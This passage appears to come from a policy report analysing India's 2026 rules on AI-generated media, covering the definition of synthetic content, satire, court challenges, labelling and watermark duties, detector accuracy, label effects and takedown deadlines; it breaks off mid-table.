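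The ban on deceptive depictions matters most for ordinary speech, and it is difficult to separate from the labelling duty. Everything that counts as SGI seems real and passes for a real person or event, and most of it shows something that did not happen. If that is enough to make a video deceptive, platforms have very little left to label. The sensible reading treats the label as part of what viewers see. A clearly marked AI video of a minister dancing is unlikely to deceive anyone, so the service labels it and leaves it up. However, this reading is not explicit in the published descriptions of the rule, and a label no longer protects viewers if someone crops it out on another site.

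It is also unclear whether the listed categories are banned in themselves or are only examples of illegal material. WITNESS reads them as examples within a wider duty to stop SGI that violates "any law for the time being in force". The Internet Freedom Foundation, whose statement appears in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), treats each category as a separate ban. On WITNESS's reading, a harmless but deceptive video breaks no law and a service need only label it. On the foundation's reading, the rule forbids deception as such, which Parliament has never done. MeitY calls the whole group "unlawful SGI", which fits WITNESS's reading better, but the label doesn't settle whether a law forbids the material.

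### Hard cases

A photo from a phone camera that smooths skin and sharpens faces meets all four tests, but the rules exempt it because the changes are routine enhancement that doesn't alter the meaning. A newspaper explainer, *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), also places automatic retouching outside the rules. Some phones go further and merge several shots so that everyone in a group photograph smiles at once, even if they never did. A judge would probably not consider that change material in a family album, but the same function applied to two rival politicians at a funeral might well change what the picture means. IndiaLaw says MeitY has yet to clarify when enhancement becomes alteration.

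The same explainer puts film effects outside the rules. This must be correct for a dragon over Mumbai, because nobody takes it for a real event. It is less certain for a war film with a photorealistic missile strike on a real airport. None of the exclusions mentions films, drama or art, so the scene falls outside the rules only because a cinema audience knows it is watching fiction. If someone posts twenty seconds of it during a border crisis, viewers no longer know that. The clip could then meet every test for synthetic media, and could even fall under the ban on fabricated events, although the studio did nothing wrong.

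Suppose a campaign uses a clone of a politician's voice to read out a speech the politician really gave in Parliament. The clip needs a label because it is synthetic and seems real, and MeitY names voice cloning as an example of SGI. Whether a service must also block it depends on whether a cloned voice reading the politician's real words is likely to deceive. A campaign that labels the clip has a good argument that it isn't. If the campaign instead passes the clip off as the original recording, it misrepresents the voice, and perhaps the event too, even though listeners aren't misled about the politician's views.

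An obvious cartoon of a minister fails the realism test whatever it shows the minister doing, and needs no label. But the definition covers audio separately, so a cartoon with an exact clone of the minister's voice could still contain SGI, at least if someone circulates the sound alone.

Realistic satire is harder to classify because the joke often depends on the scene looking real. Nishith Desai Associates expects clear parody to fall outside the definition but regards satire and re-enactment as a grey area, since they may fool some viewers and not others. For example, if a video shows a chief minister solemnly opening a pothole as a public swimming pool, most local viewers will get the joke, but someone who watches it without sound or in a state where the minister is little known may not. A label weakens the joke, and a filter that treats the clip as deceptive can keep people from seeing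 it at all. Courts deciding individual suits over AI satire also have to separate satire from deception, but they see the video in context and can hear from its maker.

MeitY treats fake certificates, official letters and identity cards as unlawful SGI, but not all of them clearly fit the definition. An identity card with a generated photograph fits because it depicts a person. A forged degree certificate is an image that looks authentic, but it is a stretch to say that it portrays an individual or event "indistinguishable" from a real one. The exclusion for good-faith documents does not apply to forgeries, but that alone does not bring them within the definition. A prosecutor can charge forgery under the general criminal code, so the gap matters more to a company that wants to know whether these rules require its image generator to refuse such requests.

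### Vagueness and satire

Critics say that "indistinguishable" gives neither users nor platforms enough guidance. They have a point, because the rules do not specify who the viewer is, how closely they look, or whether they see the surrounding post. The same video can look real on a phone and false on a large screen. The standard also changes as people learn what generated video looks like, so a clip that fooled viewers in 2024 may no longer fool anyone.

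Still, the definition is tighter than much Indian speech regulation. A moderator applying it has to decide whether something looks like a real person or event, which is a narrower question than whether it is "misleading". That may be precise enough for the duty to label, since a mistake only adds an unnecessary notice. The ban on deceptive depictions is more open to objection, because the moderator must also decide whether the depiction is false and likely to deceive, and a mistake removes the speech.

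The Internet Freedom Foundation argues that this language could capture satire, parody, political commentary and art. It also says the ban on false documents could "criminalize" legitimate work such as preparing research outputs. The claim about documents goes too far, since the rule creates no crime and the definition expressly excludes good-faith documents. The warning about satire is sounder, because satire has no exclusion of its own and a platform that is unsure about a post has good reason to delete it.

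The government does not appear to have answered these objections to the 2026 definition specifically. Its nearest reply is the FAQ's list of innocent uses. In the Supreme Court, the Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, defended an earlier amendment on false news about the government by saying there was "no intent to suppress humour, satire or critique", according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The Bombay High Court's treatment of that amendment suggests that an assurance about intent is of limited use to satirists.

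### *Kunal Kamra* and the limits of the rule-making power

In April 2023 MeitY amended Rule 3(1)(b)(v) to require intermediaries to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and magazine publishers challenged the amendment. In January 2024 two Bombay High Court judges disagreed with each other on every issue. The Supreme Court stayed the unit's notification that March, and a third High Court judge, A.S. Chandurkar, then sided with the challengers.

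In the Bombay High Court's final judgment in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (26 September 2024), Justice Chandurkar concluded that the amendment went beyond the IT Act and violated the constitutional guarantees of equality, free speech and freedom to carry on a business. He found its key phrase undefined, vague and overbroad, and held that the amendment failed the proportionality test and had a chilling effect on intermediaries. He also held that the government could not save it by offering to apply it narrowly, which makes it harder to rely on MeitY's FAQ to cure a defect in the 2026 rules.

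Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* emphasises that much of this reasoning concerned the government's position as judge of claims about itself. The SGI rules do not give the government that role. They cover deepfakes of film stars and shopkeepers as well as ministers, and the service makes the initial decision. MeitY has also defined SGI, whereas in 2023 it left "misleading" undefined. A court could distinguish the earlier case fairly easily on these points.

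The finding that the 2023 rule exceeded the Act is harder for MeitY to avoid. Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) reports that MeitY relied on section 87(1) and on clauses (z) and (zg) of section 87(2) for the SGI rules. Clause (z) covers procedures for blocking under section 69A, and clause (zg) covers the guidelines that intermediaries must observe under section 79(2). The objection is that neither clause mentions a power to decide what people may say or depict, and that MeitY has used section 79, which concerns intermediaries' immunity, to define new wrongs.

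A government lawyer would answer that the rules don't bind the speaker. They set the terms on which platforms get immunity, and a platform that disagrees can leave a video up and defend itself in court. The lawyer could add that the Supreme Court in *Shreya Singhal* narrowed the duty to remove content under the 2011 rules but let the rules stand, although they also listed content that users must not post. Justice Neela Gokhale, who dissented in the Bombay case, accepted a similar argument. In her view, a platform would lose its immunity only if the material also fell within the Article 19(2) grounds, and the challengers' fears of misuse were premature.

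That answer has a practical weakness. Justice G.S. Patel, on the majority side, called social media intermediaries a "vulnerable segment", because the threat to their safe harbour pushes them to remove material even when its legality is doubtful. A user can lose a video this way even though the rule addresses only the platform. The 2026 rules also put more pressure on platforms than the 2023 amendment did, since a service must try to prevent prohibited SGI before anyone has complained.

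The strength of the objection probably depends on whether the list of prohibited SGI covers only material that another law already forbids. If it does, MeitY has only told platforms to look out for existing offences, which section 79's guidelines can plausibly do. If it does not, the rules could also ban a realistic fake video of the Prime Minister opening a bridge that was never built. Such a video may deceive many people, but it need not defame anyone, incite an offence or threaten public order. Falsity alone is not among the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2), and a ministry that bans the video is setting a general standard for speech. A court that wanted to keep the rules could adopt the narrower reading, although the Bombay judges refused to rescue the 2023 amendment that way.

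The Bombay judgment does not bind other High Courts, and three Supreme Court judges will hear the government's appeal against it. Chief Justice Surya Kant's bench said it would lay down principles for curbing online misinformation, and he remarked that any such framework needs clearly defined safeguards.

### Challenges so far

Litigants do not appear to have challenged the SGI definition, and their recent cases concern enforcement. On 19 November 2026, the Delhi High Court issued notice on a petition by the legal news site LiveLaw. The site wants two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings restored and also contests mandatory automated blocking (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later, a national secretary of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the same court to strike down the automated blocking mandate (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes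 Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*).

Kamra has also gone back to court to challenge the IT Rules and Sahyog, the portal through which agencies send removal notices. The Bombay High Court adjourned that petition indefinitely on 11 September (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). By then the Supreme Court, at the government's request, had stayed the challenges to Sahyog pending in two High Courts while it considers whether to decide the validity of section 79(3)(b) itself (Hindustan Times, 2026, *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal*). A ruling on that section could determine how far the government may use safe harbour to control speech, even if no court interprets the term "indistinguishable".

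## Labels, embedded markers and user declarations

SGI outside the prohibited categories may stay online as long as people can tell it is synthetic. The 2026 rules divide responsibility for this between the service that produces a file and the platform that publishes it. For example, a houseboat owner in Kerala might use a video generator to make an advertisement in which an AI-generated woman welcomes guests aboard. The clip needs a label because it looks real, shows a person and an event, and breaks no law.

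### What the AI company must attach

Rule 3(3)(a)(ii) requires the company behind the generator to put an "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable" label on the video (The Gazette of India, 2026). The label must let viewers tell immediately that the video is synthetic. If the houseboat owner makes an audio clip instead, it must start with a spoken notice. The company must also embed permanent metadata or other "appropriate technical provenance mechanisms", including a unique identifier for the system that produced the file.

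Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The best-known kind for AI media is Content Credentials, a signed record of which tool made or edited a file, based on a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound in a pattern that software can recognise, so copying the picture usually copies the mark too. The rules allow either approach.

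The identifier points to the company's system, not to the houseboat owner. The rule is milder here than MeitY's March 2024 advisory, which called for an identifier traceable to the person who made the file. Police who want a name must still ask the company for its account records.

The qualification "to the extent technically feasible" applies only to the embedded marker. The rule requires the intermediary to "ensure" that "every" lawful SGI file has a visible label. A company can easily label its own generator's output. But Rule 3(3) also covers services that merely let people share SGI, and an encrypted messaging service can't see the videos its users send. A court would probably not require such a service to label videos it can't see, though the text does not exempt it.

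The rules set no size for the label. They replace the draft's 10 per cent requirement with what JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) calls a "principle-based visibility standard". Some summaries still wrongly present the 10 per cent requirement as part of the 2026 rules. The Election Commission's use of the same figure for political parties may add to the confusion.

A fixed label size is crude but easy to measure, while "easily noticeable" is more open to argument. A line of grey text in the corner might be noticeable on a television but not on a phone. The rule also doesn't specify how long the label must stay on screen, so a company could argue that showing it for the first three seconds is enough. MeitY's pending proposal would require labels to stay visible for the whole video, so a disclosure only in the opening seconds would no longer be enough, as ThePrint explained.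 Officials wanted the change because many AI videos still lacked adequate disclosure, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over 'unsatisfactory compliance'* (2026). Even if MeitY adopts it, an audio clip would apparently need a notice only at the start, so a listener who receives only the last ten seconds would never hear it.

### Keeping the markers on

Under Rule 3(3)(b), an intermediary must not "enable the modification, suppression or removal" of the label, the metadata or the identifier. The rule binds services, not their users, so the houseboat owner does not breach it by cropping out the label.

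The provision clearly covers an online editor with a button for erasing AI watermarks, provided the editor counts as an intermediary. Its wider scope is less clear, because any video-cropping tool can cut off a label, and a literal reading of "enable" would cover all such tools. It would be sensible to limit the provision to features designed or promoted for removing markers, but the text has no such limit.

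The ban could matter more for ordinary uploads. Platforms compress and resize what people post, and many have long discarded metadata in the process, partly to protect privacy, since a photograph's metadata can reveal where someone lives. A platform that discards the houseboat video's Content Credentials this way seems to be suppressing a marker that the rules require. To comply, it would have to keep the record of the tool while deleting the location, which engineers can do if the platform decides it is worth the work.

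### The declaration and the check

Rule 4(1A) applies when the houseboat owner uploads the video to a large platform. Before publishing it, the platform must ask the owner whether the video is SGI, use "appropriate technical measures" to verify the answer, and display a label if either the answer or the check confirms that it is.

Rule 4(1A) applies to "displaying, uploading, or publishing". It omits "transmission" and "sharing", which Rule 3(3) includes, so it probably does not cover private messages, even if attaching a video to a chat is technically an upload. The rule is hard to apply to live video because no platform can check a broadcast before it happens.

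If the uploader declares that a file is synthetic, the rest is simple. If the uploader says it isn't, the platform has two main ways to check. It can look for Content Credentials or a watermark, which takes little computation and is seldom wrong when it finds one. Or it can run a classifier, a program trained on real and synthetic files that estimates which kind a new file is. In a 2024 statement quoted in The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules*, Meta said it adds "AI info" labels when it detects industry-standard indicators or when people disclose that they used AI. That approach misses a synthetic video with no marker and a dishonest uploader, and Rule 4(1A) seems to require some attempt at catching it.

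The declaration will mostly identify synthetic media posted by honest users. Someone posting a fake investment tip from a film star will declare that it is not synthetic, and Rule 4(1A) sets no penalty for a false answer. Honest users will also make mistakes, since they have to decide whether smoothed skin or a replaced sky makes a video "indistinguishable" from a real event. The declaration still lets platforms label lawful advertisements and entertainment without detection, and users who answer falsely cannot claim they were never asked.

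Before MeitY adopted this design, the lawyers Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik (2025) called the draft duties technically and constitutionally problematic in *Rethinking India's Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content*.

At a closed-door meeting on 25 February 2026, five days after the rules took effect, MeitY's S. Krishnan told unprepared platforms that they should have started changing their products when the draft came out. The news site MediaNama (2026) then filed a freedom of information request to find out whether MeitY had ever told them to do so. Other officials were more accommodating, and the government would allow time to integrate labelling technology before enforcing the rules strictly, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*. Companies could not safely rely on this informal grace period, because private litigants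 and police forces need not honour it.

### When a platform "knowingly" fails

A platform does not automatically breach Rule 4(1A) if a user declares that a synthetic video is not synthetic, the classifier misses it, and it goes up without a label. A proviso deems a large platform to have failed in its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI in breach of the rules.

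Law firms have summarised that phrase differently. JSA's summary, "knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act", requires knowledge in every case. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) has "knowingly permitted or promoted, or failed to act upon" the material, which could make a failure to act enough without knowledge. JSA's version fits the phrase's grammar better, and it is also hard to see how a platform could fail to "act upon" a video it did not know was synthetic.

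The Explanation that follows the proviso supports both sides. A platform can point out that it is responsible only for taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures". A prosecutor can reply that those measures must "ensure that no synthetically generated information is published" without a declaration or label. Taken literally, that requires a result no existing detector can achieve.

Neither passage explains what counts as knowing, but a user's complaint may be enough. Rule 3(1)(cb) requires an intermediary to take "expeditious and appropriate action" once it becomes aware of a labelling violation, expressly including awareness that comes from a complaint. For the houseboat video, the appropriate action is presumably to add the label, although the rule also lists removal and suspending the account. Counting complaints seems to circumvent *Shreya Singhal*, in which the Supreme Court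 refused to let private complaints create actual knowledge. The government would probably answer that the Court was interpreting section 79(3)(b), on removing unlawful material, while labelling is a matter of due diligence under section 79(2)(c). Courts have not yet settled whether that distinction is valid.

A classifier's score is a harder case. Suppose the platform labels videos that score above 95 out of 100 and this one scored 80. A regulator could argue that the logged score gave the platform knowledge that the video was synthetic, though the platform could call it a guess. The rule's wording favours the platform, since it requires a label only where the check "confirms" that the material is synthetic. But a cautious platform would lower its threshold, because Rule 4(1A) sets no penalty for a wrong label and the platform might lose safe harbour over a missing one.

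The proviso applies when the platform "becomes aware" that it acted knowingly, or when this is "otherwise established". The proviso does not specify which official or court would establish this. In practice, the question would probably come up in a case about some other wrong involving the video.

### How often platforms label AI content

The best evidence on platform labelling comes from an October 2025 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Over three weeks, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

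Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Some of these failures began with the generators. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Other failures depended on the platform, or on the device used for the upload. The standards body IPTC reported in its account of the audit that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that other platforms missed.

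That pattern is somewhat encouraging for MeitY, because labelling works well when the generator attaches a standard marker and the platform looks for it, and the 2026 rules make both steps compulsory. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the results showed voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". But the audit was a fairly easy test, because the files came from three large companies that had promised to mark them and the auditor was not trying to hide their origin.

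The French-based non-profit AI Forensics instead examined the top search results on TikTok and Instagram and judged which posts contained synthetic images. TikTok had labelled about half of them. Instagram had labelled three of 13 (23 per cent), but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Over 80 per cent of the AI content was photorealistic, the main focus of India's definition.

None of these audits tested Indian accounts or tools. The closest to an Indian audit since the rules took effect is a keyword search by WebQoof, The Quint's fact-checking team, which found about 19 AI-generated videos connected with the state elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu between January and April 2026. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Official accounts of the Bharatiya Janata Party, the Congress party and the Dravida Munnetra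 Kazhagam had shared several, even though the Election Commission also requires parties to label such material.

The result can't show what share of Indian AI videos lack labels, because the team didn't take a random sample. The study period also began seven weeks before the rules took effect. Some of the clips may not have needed a label under the rules, such as videos of world leaders competing in the Kerala elections, which few viewers would take for real events. Others fit the definition much better, such as a manipulated scene in which Mamata Banerjee, then West Bengal's chief minister, seemed to tell an official that the situation was getting out of hand. A label might not have been enough for that clip, since it could count as a deceptive depiction that platforms must try to stop.

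### How easily markers come off

Removing a visible label takes little skill. In October 2025, about a week after OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app, the news site 404 Media reported that websites for erasing Sora's moving watermark were widespread. Metadata is even weaker, because a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without it, and it often disappears even if nobody tries to remove it. That month, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its Content Credentials metadata intact to eight large platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in its description.

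Invisible watermarks are tougher because they survive ordinary compression and resizing, but they don't reliably survive a deliberate attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added random noise to marked images and then had a generative model reconstruct them. The noise destroys the hidden pattern, and the model restores what a viewer would notice. This removed RivaGAN, one of the more resilient watermarks they tested, from 93 to 99 per cent of images, while older attacks removed it from no more than 3 per cent.

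A competition at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference challenged entrants to remove watermarks from images without degrading them. The winners reported removing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with negligible damage to the images.

Engineers have therefore not yet built the "permanent" marker that Rule 3(3) calls for. The phrase "to the extent technically feasible" presumably protects a company if such an attack defeats its watermark. It might not protect a company that relied on metadata alone, since adding a watermark is also feasible.

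How much this matters depends on who handles the file. The houseboat owner and most people who forward a clip have little reason to attack a watermark, so a robust one will probably let the next platform recognise the video. Markers work less well on more harmful files, because a fraudster can use a removal tool or an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers without adding a marker.

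### Detectors outside the laboratory

A platform that finds no marker has to rely on a classifier, and classifiers that do well in laboratory tests often do much worse on real posts. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of material that people had encountered online and submitted for checking. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, the leading open-source models scored 50 per cent lower on video, 48 per cent lower on audio and 45 per cent lower on images than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial products did better, but the best one for video was right only about 78 per cent of the time, and none matched human forensic analysts.

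Real-world posts are harder for detectors to classify because people compress them, crop them, add captions and music, and record them off another screen. People also make them with generators that did not exist when the detector's developers collected their training data. New generators keep appearing, so a result from 2024 or 2025 may overstate or understate how well a detector works today. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those.

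Indian languages add a further difficulty because most voice detectors have been trained largely on English. A detector can mistake an unfamiliar accent or sound pattern for a sign of synthesis, or miss a fake because its training data included none in that language. Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta (2025) tried to fill the gap with *IndicSynth*, a set of about 4,000 hours of synthetic speech in twelve Indian languages. It should help developers train detectors, but it does not measure how platforms' detectors perform on, say, a Bhojpuri voice note recorded in a busy street, and platforms have published little about that.

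The government is also funding its own deepfake detectors. *Saakshya*, from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras, combines several AI agents. *AI Vishleshak*, from the Indian Institute of Technology in Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, analyses audio and video and also looks for forged signatures. Ministers cited both to Parliament in August 2026 as part of the response to deepfakes, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). Accuracy results for either tool do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tools would help a court examine a single disputed recording or a platform screen millions.

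### What a good detector would do at scale

Screening millions of files is difficult even with a detector much better than those in the Chandra study, because most uploads aren't synthetic. As an illustration, suppose users upload 10 million files to a platform and 2 per cent are SGI. Suppose also that such a detector catches 90 per cent of the SGI and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other files.

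| | SGI | Other uploads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 200,000 | 9,800,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 180,000 | 490,000 | 670,000 |
| Not flagged | 20,000 | 9,310,000 | 9,330,000 |

The detector flags 670,000 files, but only 180,000 of them, about 27 per cent, are SGI. The rest are false positives. They outnumber the correct flags because 5 per cent of the far more numerous non-SGI files is more than 90 per cent of the SGI files.

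Human reviewers could sort the flagged files, but at one minute each that would take more than 11,000 hours, or about 1,400 eight-hour shifts, and reviewers often could not tell which files were SGI either. A better detector would help more. To make even half of its flags correct while still catching 90 per cent of the SGI, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 1.8 per cent.

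User declarations reduce the number of missed files but make the detector's flags less reliable. If users declare half of the SGI they post, the platform can label those 100,000 files straight away. The detector then has to find the other 100,000 among 9.9 million undeclared uploads. It catches 90,000 but also wrongly flags 490,000, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right.

The example bears on the legal meaning of "knowingly", because a flag that is wrong three times out of four is a poor basis for finding that the platform knew a file was synthetic. It is an equally poor basis for a public label. A platform that automatically labelled every flagged file would put an AI notice on 490,000 genuine ones, perhaps including a bystander's footage of police beating a protester. The officer in that footage could then cite the platform's label as proof that it was fake.

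A user whose post is wrongly labelled has little protection. The IT Rules require large platforms to notify users and hear their objections when removing a post on their own initiative, but not when labelling one. The user can complain to the platform's grievance officer, who now has seven days to resolve most complaints, by which time most people who will ever see the post have seen it.

Platforms can avoid much of this by labelling automatically only when a post has a declaration or a marker, and using classifiers to choose which popular or widely reported posts a person should review. This approach would leave some SGI unlabelled, but it is probably still what "reasonable and proportionate" ought to mean, since labelling far more genuine files than synthetic ones would make the labels useless.

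### What labels do to viewers

Even an accurate label helps only if it changes what people believe. Wittenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, ran two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw realistic images and videos in social media posts. Some labels described how the content had been made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

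India's rules require a label stating that content is synthetic. The label doesn't indicate whether the content is false, but people tend to confuse the two. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with written headlines and 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as labelling it false. India's definition of synthetic content doesn't cover text, and people may react differently to video. Still, the houseboat owner has some reason to worry that an honest label will make customers doubt the boat exists.

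People can also believe a label and still be influenced by the video. In three experiments with 673 participants in total, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings that the video was fake reduced its influence but didn't remove it, and some people who accepted the warning still relied on what they had seen when judging guilt. This matters most for material aimed at a person's reputation, where a label is a poor substitute for taking the video down.

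These experiments also assume that viewers notice and understand the label. The 2026 rules require platforms to send periodic notices to users in English or a language listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule, but do not specify a language for the label. A small English "AI info" tag on a Tamil video may therefore comply with the rules even if many viewers cannot understand it. Experiments with Indian viewers, in Indian languages, would be more useful to MeitY than further debate about the label's size.

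Missing labels can also mislead people. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found, in an experiment with 5,271 people, that putting fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made participants more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The experiment concerned text, so the effect may be weaker for AI labels. But if Indian viewers come to expect a label on every synthetic video, other people's honest labelling will make a video slightly more believable when a fraudster strips its marker and declares that it isn't synthetic.

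## Government removal notices and the three-hour deadline

Labels apply to synthetic media that may stay online. To have a video taken down, officials usually send the platform a notice under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to act on these notices, down from 36. MeitY introduced the deadline in a package of AI rules, but it applies to all unlawful content, including a defamatory paragraph, a link to a fake investment site, or genuine footage with a caption that incites violence.

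### Who may send a notice

Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules sets out how an intermediary comes to have actual knowledge of unlawful material. Until November 2025, it let any government-authorised agency send a notification, and it specified neither a minimum rank for the sender nor what the notification had to contain. Sinha traces the growth of the system to 2023, when the government authorised central and state agencies, including police officers, to send notices about content that breached any Indian statute.

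MeitY replaced the rule on 22 October 2025, with effect from 15 November. An intermediary now has actual knowledge only when it receives a court order or a "reasoned intimation, in writing". The officer who issues the intimation must be at least a Joint Secretary (a senior civil service rank), or a Director where no Joint Secretary is in post. Police notices must come from a specially authorised officer who is at least a Deputy Inspector General (a rank that usually oversees several districts), so a local police station can no longer send one on its own authority.

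The notice must state the statutory provision it relies on, the nature of the unlawful act, and the exact web address or other location of the material. Each month, an officer of at least Secretary rank, the top of the civil service, must check that the notices were necessary and proportionate. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) presents these changes as safeguards against arbitrary removal.

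They are improvements, but they leave gaps. The rule requires a legal basis but not evidence, so police can call a clip a fabricated announcement without explaining how they know. The senior officer may also act "through a single corresponding officer" in an agency, so it is unclear whether the senior officer has to read each notice. The monthly review comes after the platform has removed the post, and the rule doesn't provide for restoring a post if the reviewer disagrees with the notice. The review may also be hurried. State authorities sent about 49,000 links a month between March and July 2026. An even split among the 28 states would give each about 1,750, which at two minutes a link would take a senior official with other duties 58 hours a month to read.

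The notice goes to the platform, and the rule doesn't require anyone to tell the person who posted the material. Aga Syed Ruhullah Mehdi, the member of Parliament for Srinagar, says he learned that his Facebook page was blocked in India only when he tried to open it on 3 March 2026. Meta told the Delhi High Court that it had acted on a law enforcement notice, according to Bar and Bench's *Srinagar MP Ruhullah Mehdi's Facebook page blocked*. Mehdi says nobody gave him a copy of the notice, reasons or a hearing, and argues that section 79(3)(b) does not permit blocking a whole account without identifying specific unlawful content. The 2025 wording supports his argument because it requires the notice to give the location of the unlawful information, though an agency could reply that a page's address is a location.

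The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content* describes another such case, an account blocked for "objectionable/defaming content" about people such as the chief minister of Goa, with no individual post cited. The Supreme Court took a narrower approach in August 2026, when it told Meta to restore the pages of the Gujarat branch of the Aam Aadmi Party, an opposition party, subject to the removal of objectionable posts (Bakshi, *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages*, 2026).

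### Delivery through Sahyog

Sahyog, Hindi for "cooperation", is an online portal that the Home Ministry launched in 2024. An authorised officer enters a link to the content and the legal ground for removing it, and the portal passes the notice to the platform. Police who receive a complaint about an intimate deepfake are also supposed to report it there. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the ministry's cybercrime unit, sends its own notices and collects reports from victims across the country.

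A platform's staff can read the notices and act on them, or the company can connect its own systems to the portal, as Meta has done. According to Indian Express reporting summarised by Dureja in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, content that agencies flag on Sahyog can be removed from Meta's services without a separate human review. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the government's fact-checking unit called this account misleading and said that the connection dates from 2025 and that Meta had asked for it. If so, Meta did not build the link to meet the three-hour deadline, which came later. But the date of the link does not show whether anyone at Meta now reviews a post before it is removed.

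The rule as amended in October 2025 doesn't mention the Sahyog portal, although Human Rights Watch says the amendment formalised it. The rule only requires a notice in writing, so an officer could presumably still send a valid one by email. Under MeitY's procedure for victims of intimate imagery, platforms are to share data through Sahyog "if onboarded", which suggests that the ministry regarded joining as optional. X's resistance to joining is part of two court cases.

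### The old and new deadlines

The 2026 rules shortened the time limits for complaints from users as well as those for official notices.

| What the platform receives | Before 20 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice, Rule 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images of the complainant, Rule 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
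| Request to remove most other content that the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

By August 2026 the three-hour limit had been in force for six months, though some press reports that month called it "proposed". The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha the same month that both the three-hour and two-hour limits were existing duties, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

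When a platform receives a complaint that carries the two-hour deadline, it must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the material, a weaker duty than Rule 3(1)(d), which simply requires removal. The complaint route is also broader than its usual justification, because it covers impersonation and "artificially morphed images" whether or not they are sexual. A student whose classmates have made a fake nude of her could use it, and so could a chief minister who dislikes a satirical deepfake.

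Victims may not know that platforms now have only two hours to remove intimate imagery shared without consent. MeitY's *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2026) explains whom to approach: the platform's grievance officer, the national cybercrime portal or its 1930 helpline, the police, or a government support centre for women. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer from the platform can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee. MeitY sent the document to state governments for translation on 10 February 2026, the day it notified the two-hour limit, but the text still gave platforms 24 hours. The two-hour limit applies because the procedure does not amend the IT Rules, but a victim who relies on the document could wait most of a day before appealing.

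In other respects the procedure goes further than the rule. It directs search engines to remove the material from their results. It also directs domain registrars and content delivery networks to make the material inaccessible within 24 hours. Content delivery networks are companies that speed up websites by storing copies around the world. These instructions could matter a great deal to someone depicted in a deepfake on a pornographic site that ignores complaints, but their legal force is less certain, for the same reason as with MeitY's advisories.

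### A notice at ten past one in the morning

Suppose someone posts a video late on a Saturday in which a district official seems to announce, in Marathi, that a dam is about to release water and that three villages must evacuate. The police believe it is a deepfake and send the platform a removal notice, which arrives at 01:10 on Sunday. The three-hour deadline runs from receipt, even if nobody is on duty.

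| Step | With 36 hours | With 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
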